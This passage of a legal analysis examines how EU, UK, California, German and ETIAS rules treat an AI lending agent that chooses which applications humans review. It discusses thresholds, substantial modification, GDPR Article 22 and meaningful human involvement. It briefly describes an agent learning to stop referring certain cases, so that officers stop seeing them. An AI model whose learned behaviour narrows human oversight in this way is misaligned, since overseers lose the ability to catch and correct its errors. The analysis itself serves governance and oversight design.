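In the simplest arrangement, the provider sets the thresholds and the lender cannot change them. For example, the agent might approve applications scored at 0.60 or above, refuse those below 0.40 and refer the rest. The provider has to justify these thresholds in its risk management, test them and explain them in the instructions. The lender mainly has to check whether they suit its own customers.

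The scores may not match the repayment rates of the lender's applicants. If the provider calibrated the scores on salaried borrowers and the lender serves mostly self-employed people, a score of 0.97 might correspond to a 90% chance of repayment. Among 1,000 applicants with that score, 100 would default instead of the expected 30. The agent would refer none of them, since their scores are far above 0.60, so the lender could not detect the problem from the number of referrals.

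Both companies could be at fault. The provider should have stated whom it tested the agent on. Article 26 requires the lender to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose, to the extent that the lender controls those data. Once repayment figures show the problem, the lender can no longer defend itself by saying that it left the threshold alone. It has to tell the provider, and may have to suspend the agent until the provider has corrected the scores or the cut-offs.

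### A threshold the lender can adjust

Many deployers will want to set the threshold themselves, because they know their staff and customers. AESIA makes the deployer responsible for choosing the level of autonomy, and the provider responsible for building the mechanisms each level needs. This division fits the Act if the provider has offered and assessed several levels. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its resources, but only to implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

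The provider should therefore explain what happens when the lender changes the setting. Under a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the instructions should cover "deployer action that may influence system behaviour and performance" where this can lead to risks. For an adjustable threshold, useful instructions would give the range the provider tested and the errors to expect across that range.

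Suppose the provider tested settings that produce between 400 and 1,000 referrals a month. A lender that goes from 500 referrals to 800 is using the system normally. But suppose two officers leave, and the lender narrows the referral band from 0.40–0.60 to 0.45–0.55. If scores are spread evenly across the band, referrals fall from 500 to 250, below the tested range. The lender has departed from the instructions, which breaches Article 26 even if no one is harmed.

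The lender may also have become the provider. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. This means a change after sale that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The cut to 250 referrals came after sale, and the assessment did not foresee it. Whether it is a substantial modification therefore depends on whether oversight is still effective, for example because the lender has added other checks on unreferred cases.

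If the lender becomes the provider, it must carry out a new conformity assessment of an agent it did not build. The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

The original provider may still be to blame for what happened earlier. The Act requires oversight measures to address reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a lender might reduce referrals to save money. A provider that knows a threshold of 250 is unsafe could have the software reject it. At a minimum, the software should record who changed the threshold, when and why, because both companies will need that record if something goes wrong.

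### A rule that changes after sale

An escalation rule can also change without anyone editing the settings. Suppose the agent retrains each month on the officers' decisions. Officers approve 19 of every 20 applications that the agent refers because of a small mismatch in the address, so the agent learns to stop referring them. This may be a sensible way to save officers time, but they no longer see address mismatches, so if fraudsters start to exploit them, staff will not correct the agent. If a system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its provider to address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

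The Act allows some changes of this kind. Article 43(4), set out in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. But for a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and included it in the technical documentation.

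It is unclear how precisely the provider must describe such changes. Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system "and its performance", which suggests that describing the learning method is not enough. A statement that the agent will learn when to ask for help leaves its future performance open, so it would probably not qualify. A provider would have a better case if it had set limits in advance, for example:

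- The agent may reduce referrals, but never below 4% of applications.
- Loans above €25,000 always go to staff, whatever the agent learns.
- Each new version must refer at least as many faulty applications in a fixed test as the version that the provider originally assessed.
- If a version fails the test, the lender's system returns to the last one that passed.

The first limit would do little on its own, since an agent can keep its referral rate at 4% while referring the wrong applications. The test matters more because it checks which applications the agent refers.

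Some agents may keep learning without retraining. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning after sale as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent arguably does this if it keeps notes from earlier cases and relies on a note recording that officers always approve address mismatches. Its provider would then need to determine in advance how the notes may affect referrals, or prevent them from affecting referrals.

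Updates are different because a person decides to make them. Recital 128 lists a change of operating system or software architecture among those that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. Sysart, a vendor that writes about the Act, advises companies running their own AI platforms to check every model update, prompt change and adjustment to retrieval settings against the definition of substantial modification. This is sensible for an agent that escalates on its own judgement, because a provider that replaces the underlying model to improve its reading of bank statements may find that the agent also escalates half as often under the same written instructions.

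Who must deal with a change usually depends on who makes it. If the provider updates the agent, it remains the provider and has to assess the update. If the lender rewrites the prompt to discourage referrals, it risks becoming the provider. If another company supplies the underlying model, Article 25 requires that company and the provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The agreement should include notice of updates so that the provider can test them.

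Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent's learning goes beyond its limits, because no person made the change. The agent cannot become a provider, so the duties presumably stay with the company that designed it to learn. That company might argue that the lender's officers caused the drift by approving referrals too readily. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when a deployer's influence on a system counts as a modification.

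### Whether a referral module can escape the rules

All of these duties apply only if the system is high-risk. The draft classification guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 make it hard for a provider to avoid that classification by pointing to human review or by selling the referral function separately.

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft, human involvement counts only as evidence that the system performs a limited task, such as preparing material for an assessment.

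Article 6(3) does exempt some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. They must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The draft interprets these conditions narrowly and gives several examples of sorting and flagging:

| What the system does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
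| Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | May be exempt |
| Files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | May be exempt if it does not rank, hide or evaluate them |
| Flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant | Could be exempt |
| Labels material "useful" or "less useful", or gives it a score or rank | Not a narrow procedural task |
| Compares completed eligibility checks with past decisions and flags differences | May be exempt if proper human review follows |
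| Recommends an outcome in a specific case | Not a preparatory task |

An escalation rule that decides which applications need a person resembles the labelling of material as useful or less useful. The rule evaluates each application and also determines whether a person assesses it at all. The comparison of completed eligibility checks looks more like self-triggered review because software selects cases for people to examine again, but an official has already decided every case, so a human decision stands even if the software flags nothing.

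Article 6(3) also never exempts a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's economic situation or reliability. The lender's referral module would therefore be high-risk if it estimated how likely an applicant is to repay, even if its task were otherwise narrow.

Selling the referral function separately would not preserve an exemption either, because paragraph 75 assesses linked components, including agentic ones, as one system. A module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption when it becomes part of such a system. Suppose one company sells the credit agent and another sells software that decides which of the agent's applications go to staff. Whoever markets the two together as a credit system must cover both in its risk management, logs and conformity assessment. If the lender combines them itself, the lender may be the provider.

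The provider of the combined system will need the module supplier's help to do this, and Article 25 requires a written agreement to secure it. The agreement is not required for tools, other than general-purpose AI models, that a supplier makes public under a free and open-source licence. A provider that builds its escalation rule on open-source software may therefore have to find the software's failures on its own.

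A component stays outside the high-risk category only if it is separable and does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case. Software that sends applications in Polish to an officer who reads Polish might qualify, if every application goes to an officer anyway.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the exemption because providers assess their own systems and no authority checks the result beforehand. They add that a system meant only to support a decision may still steer it through automation bias, and that an exempt system escapes the article that addresses this bias. Under the draft, specific recommendations do not count as preparatory, which answers part of the objection. The draft also notes that providers must document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. It adds that authorities can later reclassify a system and impose penalties, but the provider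 still decides first whether its system is exempt.

The draft may still change. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

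### Alerts and thresholds in Spanish guidance and European standards

AESIA is more cautious about letting systems act alone than most readings of Article 14. For high-risk uses, its guide usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when volumes are high. It does not particularly recommend reviewing actions afterwards, because their effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. The lender's agent would not meet the recommendation to validate every action for 9,500 applications a month.

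In AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, staff handle alerts that the system or the patient triggers, but a doctor also validates each proposed dose before the patient receives it. The alerts therefore supplement human approval and do not determine when it takes place. In AESIA's other example, a system proposes amounts of public aid, and an official validates each family's amount. The guide sets no threshold for when a system should call for a person, and it does not discuss an arrangement in which most cases proceed without human involvement.

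The recommendation carries some weight in Spain, where AESIA supervises compliance, but it goes further than the wording of Article 14. The guide acknowledges that people often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many. A provider that departs from the recommendation would be wise to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and how people can still reverse a decision.

AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment to check whether overseers notice. A lender could adapt this to help test self-triggered review by planting faulty applications among those that the agent does not refer. If the head of credit finds none of them, the lender learns that its oversight depends on the agent's alerts.

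The relevant European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but was still unfinished in October 2026. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, which would oblige providers to keep their measures up to date. They suggest that a standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies. They also describe empirical testing of each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require such costly testing for every high-risk system. Until a standard exists, each provider has to choose its own threshold for referral and be ready to defend it to an authority.

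## Why data protection law asks about each decision separately

Under the third version of the lender's oversight, the head of credit can open any application and change the outcome. That may be enough for Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns whether people can oversee a system. But Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns a single decision about a single person, and whether a human took a real part in making it. If the agent refused an applicant on its own, it doesn't help the lender under Article 22 that an officer could have opened the file, or that officers carefully read 500 others.

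Laux and Ruschemeier also treat the two laws separately, arguing that a company can meet the AI Act's requirements on automation bias and still be taking automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so the lender has to comply with it now, while the AI Act's duties for its agent start in December 2027.

### What Article 22 covers and what it permits

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

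The lender's refusals clearly meet the condition about effects, because Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The second condition, expressed by the word "solely", has caused more trouble. If it meant that no human touched the process, a company could escape the rule by having a clerk press a button. The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, ruled this out in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which require human involvement to be more than a token review. In practice the threshold has varied. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) examined more than 70 court rulings, enforcement decisions and guidance documents. It found that authorities increasingly look at reporting lines and staff training to judge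 whether a human really decided, but that some courts accepted quite limited involvement as enough to avoid Article 22.

Although the article speaks of a "right", an applicant does not have to invoke it. The CJEU held that it is a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody objects. A solely automated decision with significant effects is lawful only if one of three exceptions applies:

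- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide for the same three things.

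Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or trade union membership. An automated decision may rely on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. This rule could easily apply to the lender, because its agent reads bank statements, which may show union dues or payments to a clinic.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and the GDPR's duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these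 decisions first. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a German consumer, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. A German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

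The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", and the CJEU treated it as a decision even though the lender, not the agency, sent the refusal. The judges were also concerned that the law could be circumvented. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain it to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

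Under the judgment, a signature from one of the lender's officers does not prove that a human made the decision. If the officers follow the agent's suggestion on almost every referred application, the agent may be deciding those applications too.

A high rate of agreement would be especially suspicious here because the agent refers the cases it is least sure about. Suppose it refers applications that it scores between 0.40 and 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, its best guess about these applicants is right only 50% to 60% of the time, so officers who examine the files properly should reach a different result fairly often. If they agree with the agent in 95% of cases, either they are deferring to it or the scores are miscalibrated.

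The CJEU did not specify how strongly a company must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), points out that the same score could be a decision if one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not if another bank weighs it with other evidence. A credit agency may not know in advance how its customer will use the score. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, considers SCHUFA an easy case because the facts showed that the bank exercised no discretion. She expects the "determining role" test to be harder to apply elsewhere.

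### A process with enough human review overall

SCHUFA concerned one type of score that a lender used in one way. The lender discussed here has a different process, in which people decide some applications and software decides the rest. Binns and Veale (2021) analyse such processes, which they call multi-stage profiling, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*

Their most important point for self-triggered review is that a process can have adequate human input in general and still be solely automated for some of the people in it. If the lender reversed its proportions, so that staff decided 9,500 applications a month and the agent decided 500 alone, the process as a whole would be described as human decision-making with some automation. But no human would have considered any of those 500 applications.

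In Article 22, "solely" describes the decision, and the right belongs to the person whom the decision affects. The wording therefore does not support the argument that the relevant "processing" is the lender's whole operation, and that nothing in it is *solely* automated because it includes officers and the head of credit. Accepting that argument would also let a company avoid the rule for thousands of people by employing a few officers to look at other people's files. The CJEU rejected a narrow reading in SCHUFA because it would have allowed similar circumvention.

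Binns and Veale raise four more difficulties. It may be unclear which step in a process is the decision. It is also unclear whether an effect has to be significant for the particular person or only potentially so. An early automated step may rule out some outcomes before any human is involved, as when software drops an applicant from a shortlist. Focusing on the final step may also draw attention away from earlier steps that mattered more. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, considers this last problem perhaps the most significant.

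Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators will find clear and consistent answers for many realistic processes. But their point about people who receive no review is easier to apply than their other points, because it depends only on what happened in one person's case.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The UK regulator describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

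Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22B keeps a restriction on sensitive data and rules out recognised legitimate interest as a legal basis. Otherwise, a company with an ordinary legal basis for using the data may take significant decisions automatically if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

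The phrase "in the taking of the decision" suggests that a power to step in is not enough. Section 80 supports this reading, because Parliament worded the test for the intelligence services differently, and more loosely. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The lender's third version would probably pass that test if the head of credit could change outcomes before the letters went out.

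Ministers could change the legal status of self-triggered review without a new Act. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. In principle, these regulations could accept or expressly exclude a process in which software refers selected cases for human review.

### The regulator's draft criteria

The UK's data protection regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human who is meaningfully involved should:

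- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects people to apply these criteria to every decision they make about a person. It rejects ad hoc spot checks as a way to give a whole process meaningful human involvement, because the unchecked decisions have none. The same reasoning applies to random audits. If an officer properly reviews 200 randomly chosen applications before the letters go out, a human has been involved in those 200. The audit may reveal faults that affect the other applications, but it does not change how the lender decided them.

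The ICO also does not count designing or building a system as involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a real person and cannot alter a specific outcome. This is a problem for a lender that wants to rely on having chosen its escalation rule carefully. That choice may be part of human oversight under the AI Act, but under the ICO's draft it does not help make a refusal a human decision if the system never referred the case to a person.

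The ICO had already seen hiring managers review some candidates less closely than others. It studied more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of them believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected the candidates. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report, the ICO concludes that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

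One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training requires a review of every score, but the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the red rejections are solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button each time. Whether an amber rejection is solely automated presumably depends on whether the manager actually reviewed that candidate.

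The lender's refusals are a clearer case than the red rejections, since nobody at the lender even clicks. The hiring manager reads about the strongest candidates and the lender's officers read about the doubtful ones, but in both processes nobody considers the people the software confidently rejects.

The ICO lets employers either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The ICO sampled only about 30 employers, but it also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

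Statistics about whole systems can miss this kind of automation. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites Bank of England figures for 2024 showing that 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decisions, but only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. Such a survey would probably not count the lender's agent as fully autonomous, because staff decide some of its cases, even though the agent decides 95% of applications with no human involvement.

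The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the ICO (2026). The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to the UK government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which the new body published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on the subject, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). The criteria could change, although the definition in Article 22A would remain.

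### Whether choosing who gets a human is a decision

The decision discussed so far is the agent's approval or refusal. But the agent also chooses which applicants a human will consider, and that choice might count as a separate decision about each applicant.

The UK Home Office argued that such choices are not decisions. From 2015 to 2020 it used software that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave more scrutiny to those rated higher risk. According to Palmiotto, the Home Office said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It agreed to stop using the tool before a legal challenge reached a hearing, so no court ruled on the argument.

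In 2020, a Dutch court considered SyRI, a government system that flagged people as possible benefit fraudsters. Campaigners argued that submitting a risk report about someone was itself a decision under Article 22. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a report had a significant effect on the person, though not a legal one. The court left open whether Article 22 applied, because it was reviewing the SyRI law under the European Convention on Human Rights.

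The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) describes a hospital that uses an algorithm to sort incoming patients by urgency. The ICO treats this triage as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, even though the algorithm doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. Sorting people for human attention can therefore be a decision in its own right, at least where waiting may cause serious harm.

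The ICO considers that a system makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. On that view, an escalation rule that sends every loan above €25,000 to an officer would not involve a decision by the system. A score threshold is different because the system has to evaluate the applicant before applying it. An agent's judgement that a payslip looks suspicious also goes beyond applying a simple rule.

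Calling the selection a separate decision would give little extra protection to most people the agent refuses. Not being referred harms them only because a refusal follows, and Article 22 already covers the refusal. It could matter more for people the agent refers. Suppose the agent suspects forgery unusually often when applicants are self-employed, and its referrals take three weeks. An applicant might lose a flat while waiting, even if an officer then approves the loan. The officer would have decided to approve the loan, but no human would have decided to make the applicant wait. If the delay was serious enough to count as a significant effect, there is a good argument that the referral was a solely automated decision.

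The distinction also matters if another company supplies the referral software. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, an applicant who wants to know why no human saw their case may need an explanation that only the supplier can give. If the selection is merely preparatory, the supplier might not have to provide it.

### What this means for the lender's 10,000 applications

The 500 applications that the agent refers may fall outside Article 22 and its UK replacement, but only if the officers see the full file, understand what the agent's score can and cannot show, and are free to depart from it before the lender sends its answer. They would review about 23 applications a day over 22 working days, which a small team could manage. The lender should keep a record of what the officers considered, as the ICO recommends, because Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove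 that a human actually made a decision.

The 2,000 refusals that nobody reviews are solely automated decisions, so in the EU the lender needs one of the three exceptions. If no national law authorises the decisions, the lender's best option is probably to argue that automation is necessary for entering into a contract. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna conclude from the cases that this exception can justify credit scoring only if it uses relevant information.

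The lender will find necessity harder to prove because it already has staff who decide applications. If an officer needs 20 minutes for each file, reviewing 2,000 refusals a month would take about 667 hours, or roughly four full-time officers. A lender of this size could probably afford that. It might have a stronger argument that applicants want an answer within minutes, though this justifies quick approvals better than unreviewed refusals.

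The lender could instead rely on consent by letting each applicant choose at the start between an immediate automated answer and a slower human one. The choice would have to be genuine, so the lender could not leave applicants who choose a human waiting for months.

In the UK, the lender needs one of the three exceptions only if the agent relies on sensitive data. In either case, it needs an ordinary legal basis and all four safeguards. The lender must give applicants whom the agent refuses specific information about the decision. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) reports that the draft guidance requires information about the actual outcome and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it, which a copy of the privacy notice would not provide.

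The 7,500 approvals are a less obvious case because the applicants got what they asked for, but Article 22 covers decisions with legal effects and does not require those effects to be adverse. Palmiotto reports that Veale and Binns argue this omission was deliberate, since the EU's parallel directive on law enforcement does refer to "adverse" legal effects. The UK Act makes the same distinction within a single section, requiring an adverse effect for decisions by law enforcement bodies but not for decisions under Article 22A.

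Approvals are probably covered too, because an approved loan creates a contract with a duty to repay, which is a legal effect. Some approvals will also be partly refusals, such as when the agent approves €5,000 of a requested €8,000 or sets a higher interest rate than the applicant expected. In its draft, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all their decisions unless they can confidently separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not. This should be little burden for the lender, since few people will contest a loan they wanted. In the EU, the contract exception is also easier to defend for approvals, because a quick approval usually benefits both the applicant and the lender.

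The lender could remove most of this risk by having staff decide every refusal and letting the agent complete only approvals. Officers would then handle 2,500 applications a month instead of 500, and the 7,500 approvals would still need a legal basis and safeguards. The officers would have to make real decisions, because if they only confirmed the agent's proposals, they would be in the same position as the manager who rejected the red candidates.

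### The applicant's right to demand a human

Human review has two functions in data protection law, as the London Office of Technology and Innovation explains in *Humans in the lead* (2026). It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a safeguard for people who have received an automated decision. Review that an AI agent triggers itself can serve the first function in the cases the agent refers, but not the second, because the safeguard lets the person affected choose whether a human reviews the decision.

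In an example from the ICO's draft guidance, a bank's system decides automatically whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and a human reviews the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats the original decision as solely automated. The later review is a safeguard and doesn't change how the bank made the decision.

The right is most valuable when the agent fails to refer a case that it should. Suppose the agent misreads an applicant's payslip and records a monthly income of €400 instead of €4,000. It refuses the application with high confidence and does not refer it. The applicant knows what they earn and can point out the mistake.

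Applicants can also supply information the agent never had, such as a new job that starts next month. The rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision exist partly for this reason. When the agent itself chooses to refer a case, an officer may see only the evidence the agent collected.

Applicants can use this right only if they know that it exists and that software alone decided their case. The GDPR requires companies to disclose automated decision-making and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a CJEU ruling of February 2025 under which a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put the matter before the authority or court. A full explanation of the lender's procedure would arguably include the rule that kept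 the application away from staff.

The lender must not let the agent decide which requests for human intervention to grant. It could use software to collect documents and send each request to the right officer. But if the agent could dismiss a request as groundless, the applicant would once again depend on the agent's judgement to reach a person. The lender also needs enough staff to handle the requests. If a tenth of the 2,000 refused applicants asked for intervention, officers would have 200 more files a month, and the lender could not reduce that number by adjusting the agent's threshold for referral.

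### California's definition and the proposed change to Article 22

California has adopted a similar test in its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules received final approval in September 2025, and Rijo reports that the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

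These requirements are close to the ICO's criteria on competence, authority and the information a reviewer considers. The definition does not expressly reject spot checks, but it leads to the same result, because a reviewer who never opens a file cannot have analysed its output. If California's rules applied to the lender, its 9,500 unreferred cases would lack human involvement. Approvals would count too, because the regulations cover decisions that result in the "provision or denial" of lending services. In practice, California's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law.

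California also generally requires businesses to let consumers opt out of the use of automated decision-making technology for significant decisions. A business can avoid this requirement by letting consumers appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the result. Because the consumer starts the appeal, a system's own referrals to a human could not replace it either.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The new text would list the circumstances in which a company may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. This would remove the main objection to the lender's 2,000 refusals, which is that four more officers could review them.

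The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026, and it does not appear to have been adopted by early December. In an October account of the law, Rijo still gives the existing wording of Article 22 and says the Commission tried to change how authorities read it. Even under the proposed wording, the lender would have to justify each automated decision under one of the exceptions, and applicants would keep their right to human intervention.

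## Statutes under which software selects the cases officials review

Article 22 of the GDPR permits solely automated decisions if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards. A few laws also let software select which cases an official reviews. They mostly concern public authorities, and none interprets Article 14 of the AI Act, but they show the conditions legislators and judges have set for letting software make that selection.

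### German tax assessments

Since 1 January 2017, German tax offices have been able to assess someone's tax without an official reading the return. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, the *Abgabenordnung* (1976), lets them issue, correct or cancel an assessment entirely by automated means, using the return and other information they hold, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Under the section, the authority has made its decision when the computer finishes processing.

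Tax authorities also have an older duty to investigate the facts of a case on their own initiative, including facts that favour the taxpayer, as the research service of the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, explains. Section 88(5) reconciles this duty with automation by letting software assess whether a case needs further investigation. The code calls this software a risk management system, which is different from the risk management that the AI Act requires of providers. It must meet at least four requirements:

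- Random selection sends a sufficient number of cases to officials for comprehensive review.
- Officials check the matters that the system has flagged.
- Officials can select cases themselves for comprehensive review.
- The authorities regularly review whether the system is achieving its objectives.

Suppose a nurse claims €1,200 for travel to work and €900 for training courses, and the system flags the travel claim. An official must check that claim but may never look at the training claim, because the code requires comprehensive review only for cases chosen at random or by an official. If the system is bad at spotting false training claims, officials may not learn this from flagged cases, but they could learn it from a random case, where they examine the whole return. The code does not specify how many random cases are "sufficient", which depends partly on how rare the errors are.

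The power to select cases is useful when an official has information that the system lacks, for example that a local restaurant has been hiding cash income. The official can select the owner's return for review even if every figure in it looks normal. Random selection still sends some unflagged cases to officials when nobody suspects anything.

Taxpayers can also bring in an official themselves. Under section 150(7), a return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must include a field where taxpayers can state anything they think calls for an official. Section 155(4) treats an entry in this field as a reason for an official to handle the case. The nurse could write that her employer reported the wrong salary, and an official would have to handle her case even if the system detected nothing unusual.

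Taxpayers use the German field before the decision, whereas applicants normally use the right to human intervention in data protection law after an automated decision. The taxpayer does not have to show that the software made a mistake. The field does little to catch tax evasion, since someone who has invented a deduction is unlikely to ask for an official. Random selection and the officials' own choices have to catch those cases. A taxpayer who leaves the field empty can still object to the assessment, generally within a month, and the authority must then re-examine the whole case.

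The code gives little detail on how the software chooses cases. For taxes that the German states collect on behalf of the federation, such as income tax, the states' highest tax authorities settle the details in agreement with the federal finance ministry. They must not publish those details if doing so could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This secrecy makes sense, because people who knew that the system ignored training claims below €1,000 could claim €999. But it also prevents taxpayers from checking whether the system flags people like them unusually often.

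*Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the German procedure, presumes that the systems use AI, although the secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Section 88(5) does not exclude AI and refers only to automated systems, so the four requirements apply equally to a list of fixed conditions and a trained model. The regular review is therefore an important safeguard, but the code does not require an outside body to carry it out or anyone to publish the results.

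### A travel application with no hit and one with a hit

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is meant to screen people who can visit most of Europe without a visa, such as British and American tourists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) sets out the procedure, but no traveller has gone through it yet. In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. The official website now describes the system as "currently not in operation", according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026). In October, Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that a start in 2026 was unlikely.

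Suppose a Canadian teacher applies online to visit Lisbon for a week. The central computer system checks that the form is complete and that she has paid. It then compares her details with earlier applications, with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime, and with a set of risk indicators. It also checks her answers to questions on topics like past convictions.

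If the system finds no match, or "hit", it issues the authorisation automatically, without an official reading the application. The authorisation lasts for three years or until her passport expires, whichever comes first, but it does not guarantee entry. A border guard still checks her when she arrives, though the guard normally sees only the authorisation's status, not the application.

If her name and date of birth resemble those of someone on the watchlist, the system must consult the ETIAS Central Unit, a team at the EU's border agency that works day and night. The team has 12 hours to check whether the data match. If they do not, and there is no other hit, staff delete the false hit and the system issues the authorisation. If the data match, or doubts about her identity remain, the application goes to a national unit in one of the member states.

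Regulation 2018/1240 requires the national unit to process the application manually and to issue or refuse the authorisation. The applicant normally receives a decision within 96 hours of applying, or later if the unit asks for documents or an interview. The staff member who assesses the risk must record the result and the reasons. If another member state supplied the data behind the hit, that state has 60 hours to give an opinion, and silence counts as a positive opinion.

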